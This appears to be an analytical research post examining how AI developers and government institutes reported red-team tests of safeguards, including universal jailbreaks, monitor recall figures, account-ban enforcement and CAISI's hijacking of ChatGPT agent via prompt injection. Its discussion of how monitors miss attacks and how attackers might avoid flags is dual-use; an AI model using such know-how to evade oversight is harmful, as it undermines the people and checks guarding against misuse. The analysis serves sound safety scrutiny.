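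In August 2025, about three weeks before the September post, Anthropic published error rates for another classifier, which it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, had been red-teaming Claude since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

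According to Anthropic, NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, and the company turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then ran artificial test prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked that the scores matched the correct labels. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

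The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. It labelled the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, the reported figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even if the classifier got all 80 right, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%, which would be high in real use, where hardly anybody asks about nuclear weapons. After deployment, Anthropic found that the classifier had wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool then recognised as harmless. The company gave no error rates for this real traffic.

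The 94.8% figure comes from prompts with known labels, not from people trying to defeat the classifier, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks. It is also flattering, which makes it easier for a company to publish. Even so, working with a government on a dangerous subject evidently doesn't rule out publishing numbers. This project involved classified information and a national security agency, and the public still learned the error rates, the approximate size of the test and the division of labour.

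### Which details would help attackers

The obvious defence of the September post is that more detail would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic has made this argument about other documents. It removed material from the public version of its May report partly because the material "could enable threat actors", and partly to protect proprietary information and unfinished analyses. It has also withheld its specific threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse.

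The argument is convincing for attack methods. An attacker could try a working prompt immediately, perhaps on another company's model with weaker filters. Even a precise description of what a classifier fails to detect would save them a lot of searching.

That argument is much less convincing for totals. Suppose Anthropic had written, to use invented numbers, that the institutes found nine universal jailbreaks, that these took 60 hours each on average, and that eight failed when the institutes retried them. An attacker would have learned almost nothing about how to build a tenth. Anthropic has already published its own 50-hour average and calculated that its top bounty would pay a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour at that pace, so the risk of encouraging attackers with a low number of hours seems a weak reason to withhold the institutes' average.

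Some figures need more care. Publishing a failed retest would reveal that a weakness remains, so the company might reasonably wait until it has fixed the problem. Success rates for each class of attack would show which class works best, which is a reason to publish only the overall rate.

A better objection is that the numbers would be hard to interpret. Expert testers drop approaches that aren't working, and the system changes while they attack it. The success rate per query also depends on how many hopeless queries they send. I agree, but this is a reason to publish the hours and testing conditions with the counts, as Anthropic did for its public challenge.

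The September post gives more detail about methods than results. Anthropic names the classes of attack and, for prompt injection, gives an example of what the testers did, but it includes no figures and gives no reason for omitting them. A wish to keep information from attackers can't by itself explain why it would describe the methods but not the figures. Other possible reasons are the institutes' confidentiality rules, the company's commercial interests, or the difficulty of producing a fair number.

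## OpenAI's account of tests on its biological safeguards

OpenAI described UK AISI's attacks on its biological safeguards three times in 2025: in the July system card for ChatGPT agent, the August system card for GPT-5, and the 12 September post. Unlike Anthropic's September post, these accounts give some counts of what the testers found. The counts and the wording about repairs differ between accounts, so readers have to work out what OpenAI was counting each time.

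### What the monitor's scores mean

In July, OpenAI published two main scores, recall and precision, for each tier of its monitoring system. The first tier is a topical classifier, and the second is a reasoning monitor that checks what the classifier flags. Recall is the share of target text that a tier catches, and precision is the share of flagged text that is actually target text.

| Tier | Task | Test material | Recall | Precision |
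|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from everything else | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology | Deliberately hard cases, with labels by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The classifier missed 4% of the biology text in its test, and about a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology. Those false alarms matter little, because the reasoning monitor rechecks flagged text. The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous text in its own, harder test, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable.

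The system blocks a dangerous item only if the classifier passes it to the reasoning monitor and the monitor also catches it. Multiplying the two tiers' recall figures gives 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80, so together they would catch about 80% of dangerous items, less than either would alone. OpenAI presumably accepts that loss because running a reasoning model on every conversation would be slow and expensive.

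The 80% figure does not estimate how the system performs in use. The classifier's recall was measured on biology text in general, most of it presumably harmless. Dangerous requests could be easier than average to recognise as biology, or harder if disguised. The reasoning monitor's recall was measured on cases that OpenAI chose because they were hard: jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline questions about dual-use biology. The monitor would probably do much better on plain requests for help with a weapon. The system also checks each turn of a conversation at several points, so it may later catch something it missed at first.

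A more serious problem is that multiplying the rates assumes the safeguards catch or miss each dangerous item independently. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and each has a 20% chance of getting through. Under independence, all ten would get through about once in ten million tries. But a universal jailbreak that gets one answer past both tiers will usually get the other nine past them too. Average recall on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to the threat from universal jailbreaks, which worries OpenAI most.

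In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported testing an earlier reasoning monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged in about a thousand hours of work. The monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI warned that the test did not simulate attackers who try new strategies after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. UK AISI first attacked o3 and an early version of the safeguards, which probably included this monitor or one like it. Its testers later found several universal attacks.

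The July test deliberately included jailbreaks that had beaten a previous version of the monitor, so the fall from 98.7% in April to 83.8% in July doesn't mean that the monitor got worse. OpenAI doesn't split the July score by type of case, so the missed 16% could be mostly jailbreaks that it already knew about, or mostly borderline questions about dual-use biology, where a miss would hardly matter.

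In August, OpenAI republished the same scores. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, so the company did not retest them. Refusal training had improved in the meantime. On the hard prompts from specialist red-teamers, gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable response 92.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT agent and 82.9% for o3.

### What UK AISI could see, and the questions it asked

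According to OpenAI's September post, UK AISI's testers received safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the monitoring models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before giving its verdict, which let them see why a monitor had flagged something.

OpenAI also switched off some of the safeguards during testing and built custom configurations in response to the results. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. In each cycle, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it before the next attack.

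In July, OpenAI wrote that the institutes red-teamed its models and monitors using "specific queries provided by OpenAI", a constraint that its September post leaves out. A fixed set of questions lets both sides compare one round with the next and agree on what counts as a success. But it also determines what "universal" means, since an attack that works on every question in a set of five is a lesser achievement than one that works on a hundred. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set.

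A set written by the developer is also unlikely to expose dangerous subjects that the developer has overlooked. UK AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", so its results show how well the safeguards enforced those policies, not whether the policies were right. OpenAI conceded in July that experts disagree about where to draw the line in dual-use biology, and that some high-risk content might therefore get through. It considered the risk small because its policy errs towards blocking too much. UK AISI's team included biosecurity specialists and had the policy text, so it was well placed to judge that claim, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it did.

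The practice continued in 2026, when UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had provided.

CAISI's part in the biological work is unclear. July's card says CAISI and UK AISI had early access to attack these safeguards, and August's card says both institutes evaluated GPT-5's safeguards. Neither card attributes a specific finding about the biological safeguards to CAISI, and the only vulnerabilities that the September post credits to CAISI concern the security of ChatGPT agent. CAISI may have found nothing, or OpenAI may have left out CAISI's findings.

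### Seven attacks, one jailbreak and more than a dozen reports

| Account | System attacked | What OpenAI counted | Number | State of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, ChatGPT agent card | o3 with earlier safeguards, then early versions of ChatGPT agent | Universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent | 7 | All "patched", with further testing to come |
| August, GPT-5 card | gpt-5-thinking and its safeguards | Jailbreaks of the model's refusals | "Multiple" | Not stated, except for the one below |
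| August, GPT-5 card | gpt-5-thinking and its safeguards | Jailbreaks that evaded every layer | 1 | "Being patched" |
| September post | Safeguards including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from May to August | Detailed vulnerability reports | More than a dozen | Several kinds of fix, with no tally |

The testers started on o3 and went through four rounds of attack and repair. The July figure of seven includes only universal attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent. It would exclude any attack that worked on o3 but failed on the newer product, or that worked on only a few questions.

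The August system card covers a different model, gpt-5-thinking. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that got the model to answer forbidden questions without making it less capable, but the monitor flagged the answers. Only one jailbreak got past all the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was new or a variation on one of the seven jailbreaks from July.

In September OpenAI counted vulnerability reports, which do not necessarily correspond to single attacks. One report could cover several related jailbreaks, or a fault that involves no jailbreak. For example, OpenAI mentions configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

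These numbers are compatible. If July's seven attacks and the August jailbreak that beat every layer each had their own report, they would account for eight of at least thirteen reports. The other five or more could be configuration faults, jailbreaks that defeated only the model's refusals, and attacks on o3 that didn't carry over. OpenAI doesn't publish the breakdown, so other breakdowns are possible, but there is no sign that it concealed attacks in one account and revealed them in another.

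On 17 July, OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven universal attacks. Three weeks later, it reported that the same testers had an attack that evaded every layer of safeguards around GPT-5, and it released the model while still working on the repair. GPT-5 shared its monitoring models with ChatGPT agent, which was already in public use, so the attack could presumably evade that product's monitoring too. ChatGPT agent's own refusals might still have stopped it.

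OpenAI has not separately reported that it fixed the August jailbreak. On 5 September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions, and said the company was still strengthening the model's protections. A week later, the September post mentioned improvements to the monitor against "a set of universal jailbreaks" from UK AISI. That set may well have included the August jailbreak, but the post doesn't mention it.

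The September post's more general claim, that the safeguards became substantially stronger, has some outside support. AISI lists only a short notice about the biological tests, but the head of its red team, Xander Davies, confirmed in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that they had fixed a number of attacks together. He also said that some models' safeguards had improved a great deal. His team had broken one model in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break another model released six months later.

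Davies didn't name either model, so the seven-hour figure can't be attributed to an OpenAI model. However, FAR.AI, a research organisation that red-teamed GPT-5 for OpenAI, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. The improvement was therefore probably real. Davies added that his team had so far jailbroken every model it had tested, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries.

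### Which repairs had a retest

OpenAI has a procedure for fixing jailbreaks after a model is released. A team may check that it can reproduce the attack, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. Adding a jailbreak to the safety tests should help stop it from working again after later changes. The published steps don't include asking the person who found the jailbreak to try it again.

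| Repair | Account | Reported retest |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for seven universal attacks | July | None yet; OpenAI said it would share the updated system with the testers |
| Patch for the jailbreak that evaded every layer | August | None; the work was unfinished |
| Improvements to the monitor against UK AISI's universal jailbreaks | September | By OpenAI, which measured the monitor against them but published no score |
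| Changes to product configuration | September | None |
| Fixes to the implementation of policy enforcement | September | None |

The only repair with a reported retest is therefore one that OpenAI tested itself. The retest was sensible, but it used attacks that OpenAI already knew.

UK AISI must have done some retesting too, because it attacked successive versions of the safeguards for about three months. The testers would probably have noticed if an old attack still worked. UK AISI's reported view that the system became substantially stronger presumably rests on this experience, and is the closest thing to a retest result in any of the accounts. But that view is about the system as a whole, which could have improved even if one repair failed.

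### Would a real attacker have been banned?

Besides its filters, OpenAI relies on reviewing and banning accounts. In August it argued that anyone creating the jailbreak that evaded every layer would have triggered many flags along the way, leading to an account review and eventually a ban. In September it made the same argument about anyone developing a universal attack on the full system.

Banning attackers works only if they make many failed attempts, the monitor flags those attempts, and reviewers act on the flags early enough for a ban to help. UK AISI's tests provide evidence about the failed attempts and the flags, but not about reviewers or bans, because OpenAI had disabled bans for the testers.

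In July, OpenAI described a separate exercise for testing the later steps. It sent two days of traffic from its red-teamers through the enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then reviewed and banned the accounts.

This is a good result because it shows that human reviewers received flags and acted on them, at least when users persistently asked for dangerous biology. But OpenAI doesn't say how many red-teamers were active. If there were 16, the size of one of its expert campaigns, a perfect result would still be compatible with a system that misses up to about 17% of such users.

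There is also no indication that the red-teamers tried to stay out of the queue. Their job was to get forbidden content, and unlike someone planning an attack, they had no reason to be discreet about it. OpenAI evidently takes this risk seriously, since it lists the use of multiple accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit and has measures to stop banned users from returning. The exercise, as described, didn't test those measures.

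OpenAI also does not report how many harmless users were in the same queue. A monitor could put every red-teamer in the queue by flagging everyone who discusses viruses. As an invented example, suppose one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. Reviewers could still find the worst accounts by looking for repeated flags, which would probably reveal a persistent attacker. But a queue that works for two days of red-team traffic may be much slower when it covers the whole public.

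OpenAI expects a weapons project to need the model's help for weeks or months, so a ban after several days could still interrupt one. Finding a jailbreak can take only hours, so even a ban the next morning can come too late to prevent it. Davies put the time at about five hours for biological misuse on one unnamed model. In 2026 his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

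Banning an account also doesn't stop the attack from working. Most of the flags come while somebody is developing a universal jailbreak. Once the jailbreak evades every layer, the live filters no longer flag it, and the attacker can use it from another account or share it. The earlier flags are then most valuable for helping OpenAI reconstruct the attack and patch it. OpenAI's repair team looks for jailbreaks in production traffic, but the company reports no test of whether this would have found UK AISI's attacks.

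The number of flags also matters a lot, and OpenAI says only that it was "large". Suppose each flag has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who triggers 50 flags would escape a ban about 60% of the time, and one who triggers 500 less than 1% of the time. Even weak enforcement would therefore catch nearly everyone who used a single account and triggered several hundred flags, but it would catch far fewer of those who triggered a few dozen. Automated attacks probably trigger flags at the high end of this range. The New York Times describes UK AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system before the attack worked, which would be hard for a company to overlook.

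If OpenAI published the number of flags UK AISI's testers triggered, it would be hard to infer how many a real attacker would trigger. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning, so they probably needed fewer attempts than an equally skilled outsider, which would make the count too low. But they also knew they couldn't be banned, so they had no reason to limit their flags, while an attacker who feared a ban might work more slowly and trigger fewer. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

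The configuration faults that UK AISI found, described in the September post, are a more direct problem for the argument. They let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, so an attacker who found one might have raised few flags or none. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but they show that the number of flags depends on the route an attacker takes. The same post mentions fixes to "policy enforcement implementation". If this refers to the process for reviewing and banning accounts, UK AISI had also found faults in the mechanism that OpenAI was relying on.

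Enforcement is also harder in the API, where OpenAI may be unable to ban an attacker without also banning the business whose product the attacker is using. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that businesses can use to tell it which end user sent a request, so that OpenAI can block only that person. The identifier is optional at first. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it will recommend the identifier, and it may cut off a business that declines. The exercise in July took place before GPT-5's release in the API, so it can't show how well this arrangement works.

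A better test would combine the two that OpenAI ran. Skilled attackers would work with only public information and with account bans active, and OpenAI would record how many completed a universal jailbreak before losing their accounts. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a developer could use such red-teaming results to estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards, and feed that estimate into a quantitative risk model. Davies co-wrote the paper, so UK AISI's red team would have known what figures the method needs.

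OpenAI has not said publicly how much effort UK AISI's attacks took, in hours, flags or accounts, though its internal safeguards reports may include this. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of several developers' safety claims, concludes that OpenAI offered decent evidence that its safeguards were fairly robust, but not a full safety case. That seems about right, based on what is public.

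## OpenAI's account of the security test of ChatGPT agent

The September post also covers CAISI's attacks on ChatGPT agent, which tested whether an outsider could turn it against the person using it. In the biological tests, testers tried to get forbidden information, and company policy defined success. This test needed no such policy, because success meant taking over a user's session.

Banning accounts also does little against this kind of attack, because someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need an OpenAI account and may not have one.

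### From early access to repair

OpenAI describes the July test as a preliminary step into a new kind of red-teaming. CAISI's team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. It used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release.

The team found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, so the attacker would presumably have controlled that machine and not the user's own laptop, though any email account open on the virtual computer would still have been exposed.

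CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of the product's other security measures. On further analysis, it found an attack that bypassed those measures. The attack combined the vulnerabilities, which were conventional software flaws, with agent hijacking, and it worked about half the time. CAISI had also used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

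CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* differs from OpenAI's post on one point. It says that OpenAI's own engineers thought the flaws could not be exploited, which would make the company look complacent. The article was summarising OpenAI's post and cites no other source for this claim, so it probably misread the post. An account from CAISI would settle which version is correct.

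The early misjudgement, whoever made it, shows why the combined expertise mattered. A tester who looked only at the software might have reported the two bugs as harmless, and one who looked only at the model would probably have missed them.

OpenAI doesn't say when the flaws were discovered, reported or fixed. It released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and CAISI apparently found the flaws in the released product, so the public version probably had them for at least a few days. If OpenAI fixed them in July, the exposure lasted two weeks at most. The only firm upper limit is eight weeks, the time between the release and OpenAI's post. OpenAI doesn't say whether it looked for signs that anyone else had used the flaws.

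OpenAI also doesn't specify what it fixed. Fixing either software flaw might have been enough to stop the attack, and a company can do that quickly on its own servers. OpenAI is much less likely to have made the agent immune to hijacking in a day, since CAISI expects hijacking to remain a problem for agents. The fix therefore probably stopped this attack but left the agent open to other hijacking attempts.

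### What "approximately 50%" leaves open

OpenAI doesn't report how many times CAISI tried the attack. If it worked in 5 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24% to 76% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). If it worked in 50 of 100, the interval is about 40% to 60%.

A reader would also need to know what varied between attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who can try three times would succeed at least once in 87.5% of cases. But if the attack always works under half of the conditions CAISI tried and never under the rest, repeating it under the same conditions doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

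*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, describes attempts to make an agent perform five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to holding the user's files to ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success in every case, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so in some cases the attack must have failed almost every time. The average also hid differences in severity, since running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

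None of this matters much for deciding whether to fix ChatGPT agent, because an attack that hijacks a quarter of the sessions it targets is also an emergency.

The number of attempts matters more for a retest. If the attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row would be fairly good evidence that the repair had worked, because an unrepaired system would produce them only about 3% of the time. If the true rate was 24%, an unrepaired system would produce five failures about a quarter of the time, and a tester would need 11 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Engineers can also inspect a repaired software flaw directly, but OpenAI reports neither an inspection nor a retest by CAISI.

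### A 95% score and a working attack

In its July system card, OpenAI had published the percentage of test cases in which the agent resisted planted instructions. The table compares these scores with those of two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or attempts to extract data, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
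| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Stealing data the agent would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 95% score applies to only one class of planted instructions, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* calls it a "95% defense rate against documented attack vectors" and an industry benchmark. ChatGPT agent scored lower on the two tests of data theft in the visual browser, which are closer to what CAISI's attack could have achieved. It also did slightly worse on those tests than Operator with o3. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, although it gives sample sizes for several others in the same card.

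OpenAI warns that the scores measure only the model's behaviour, without the product's other defences. These include automated monitors and a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent if the user stops paying attention while the agent is logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account. The model fails in a third of cases, so it needs these defences. CAISI's attack got past "various AI-based security protections", but OpenAI doesn't say which.

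A resistance score of 95% is consistent with an attack that works half the time. The score estimates how often the model resists attacks from the visual-browser test, which OpenAI built from scenarios that red-teamers had already found. CAISI wanted to know whether it could find any attack that worked against the product. An agent could resist 999 attacks out of 1,000 and still fail against the last one every time, and a real attacker would use that one. The scores also couldn't have revealed two flaws in the software around the model.

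CAISI had already compared existing attacks with attacks developed for a particular model. For its January 2025 article, it used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services that researchers at ETH Zurich had built for testing agents. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against that model using some of the tasks in one environment, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in three other environments they were not designed for.

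The model was the same throughout, so the rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks. A high score against old attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists a determined attacker. Benchmark results, such as the Operator figures, are still useful for comparing products because every product faces the same cases. CAISI's result shows that ChatGPT agent was insecure when released, despite pre-launch testing by OpenAI and several outside cybersecurity organisations. It doesn't show that the product was less secure than its rivals, because finding one working attack depends on the searchers' skill and time.

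### How finders and vendors usually disclose flaws

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, the vendor fixes it, and each can then publish an advisory. The flaw may also get a CVE identifier, a reference number from an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the number lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same flaw. A full advisory also gives the affected versions and a timeline.

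OpenAI follows much of this practice when it finds flaws in other companies' software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), published about a month before the CAISI test, announced OpenAI's rules for reporting such flaws. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, a report typically includes the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the problem. CAISI's private report to OpenAI may have been just as thorough, but the public got a description of the impact, the month of the test, an approximate success rate and the speed of the repair.

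Information about affected versions can be useful even for ChatGPT agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Its users had no update to install, and the repair presumably reached all of them at once, but hosted products can have CVE records too. MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025) describes a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed a type of image file, and gives 30 March 2025 as the end of the affected period. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes a flaw in Operator that could let a fake browser display capture a user's login details. A similar record for ChatGPT agent would have shown users when they had been exposed, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

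In the CAISI case, the claim of a repair within one business day comes only from OpenAI. In a more recent case, the finder also published an account. In June 2026, the security firm Zenity reported a flaw in ChatGPT's workspace agents that could have let an attacker trick an employee into launching an agent under the attacker's control. Kevin Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek that Zenity disclosed the flaw on 4 June and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity explained the flaw in two posts, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*.

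People who find security flaws can also contradict or complicate the vendor's account. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports that the security firm Tenable published a set of flaws in ChatGPT and said that OpenAI had fixed some but that several remained. If part of CAISI's attack had still worked after the repair, readers of OpenAI's post would have had no way to know.

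OpenAI ordinarily asks people who report flaws in its systems to keep the details private while it works on a fix. A 2024 version of its bug bounty rules required them to wait until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The September post came within 90 days of any date in July, so the delay was not unusual. However, CAISI did not publish an advisory afterwards, which was a departure from common practice.

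The AI Agent Index, a public database of agent products, shows how easily such a finding can be missed. Its entry for ChatGPT agent lists SecureBio as the only outside tester and records "None found" under known incidents. The entry mentions GPT-5.1, so someone was still editing it after the September post. The lack of an advisory can't fully explain the omission, because the entry also leaves out UK AISI and FAR.AI, which OpenAI named in the system card. A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited also may not count as an incident. Still, a CVE record would have given the Index's compilers another chance to find the flaw.

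### What CAISI has published on agents since

No advisory, CVE identifier, CAISI report or retest result has become public for the two ChatGPT agent vulnerabilities. NIST referred readers to OpenAI's post. In December 2025, CAISI updated its January article on hijacking, but the only experiments it describes are still those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In early 2026, CAISI published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some models were hijacked much more often than others, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't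 true. The article mentions CAISI's earlier hijacking research and hijacking results for the Chinese DeepSeek models, but not the ChatGPT agent test.

The underlying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, also considers whether the user would notice an attack. A hijacked agent can carry out a harmful action and then give a final answer that looks normal. Users who read only that answer may never learn of the attack, so it is risky to rely on their complaints to detect attacks.

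The contest doesn't show whether OpenAI's repair held, because participants attacked models in set scenarios and not the ChatGPT agent product with all its defences. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers about a subject closer to the July test, the risks that arise when a model's outputs are combined with the functions of ordinary software, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. In February it started an initiative on agent standards that includes research on agent security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

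By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. That month CAISI helped issue NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction. But a footnote treats actions caused by a malicious prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker gave the instructions. A hijacking like the one CAISI demonstrated on ChatGPT agent would therefore not normally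 count as a control incident, so the advice on public reporting would not clearly apply to it.

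## What the institutes published under their own names

NIST's notice of 25 September 2025 contained no findings, but five days later NIST published CAISI's figures on the safeguards of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. UK AISI published results on safeguards in December without naming any developer. In 2026 it reported a universal jailbreak of a named OpenAI model.

### A 40-fold difference in effort

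The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. For the chapter on safeguards, the institute's red-teamers posed as attackers and tried to get answers that broke each company's policy. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, whereas the jailbreak in Anthropic's May study left Claude much less useful.

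The chapter also compares two leading systems released six months apart. It gives the same times as Davies, ten minutes of expert effort for one and more than seven hours for the other. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so the institute gives a figure of about 40.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, and both produced universal jailbreaks that worked about equally well. But the ten-minute attack was already public, while the expert had to invent the seven-hour one.

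The ratio therefore compares the time needed to look up a public vulnerability with the time needed to find a new one. This is fair in one sense, since criminals can look things up too, but it leaves out the time somebody else spent discovering the public vulnerability, which may have been hours. If someone published the newer jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, at least until the company patched it. The ratio also uses only one system for each time, so it doesn't show how much such times vary.

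UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance score doesn't by itself measure risk, because it doesn't reflect whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The ratio is weak evidence about safeguards outside biology, which UK AISI calls one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of malicious request. One reason is that a company may build a monitor for a single subject and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. Even within a subject, protection was uneven, and some models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

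Safeguards also varied between companies. Some very recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest to attack AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

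### Why the trends report cannot confirm either company's account

In the chapter, UK AISI names OpenAI's method of safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples of the added layers that preceded the progress it saw, but it doesn't give a test result for either. It doesn't label any models or companies in its figures, and it warns that it did not set out to compare developers.

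Without those labels, a reader can't tell how much of the 40-fold difference is improvement, because the two systems may have come from different companies. UK AISI found elsewhere in the chapter that two recent models can need very different amounts of expert time in the same subject, so a large gap could arise because one developer was more careful than the other, without either having improved. UK AISI's broader judgement that it has seen "significant progress" in certain systems is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, since it presumably draws on many more tests.

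The report supports the general claim that good safeguards became harder to break during 2025. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its biological safeguards became substantially stronger between May and August, and with Anthropic's claim to have fixed what the testers found. But the report would probably have looked much the same if one of those claims had been false. Progress at one company would be enough for the report to find "significant progress" in certain systems, and a failure at another would not show in the aggregate findings.

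Even with the names added, some results may apply to a configuration that the public never used, because UK AISI tested some models before release or with safeguards that differed from those on the public version.

Anonymity may have made it easier for UK AISI to state flatly that it had broken every system, because the report did not tie that finding to any one company's product.

### CAISI's figures on DeepSeek

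NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

In the jailbreaking test, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common technique. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. In the hijacking test, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents running on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment.

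NIST's summary reports that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as the US agents to obey the attacker, but it doesn't give either rate. The rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 60% and 5%. The summary also doesn't give separate results for each US model, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4 refused more often than GPT-5.

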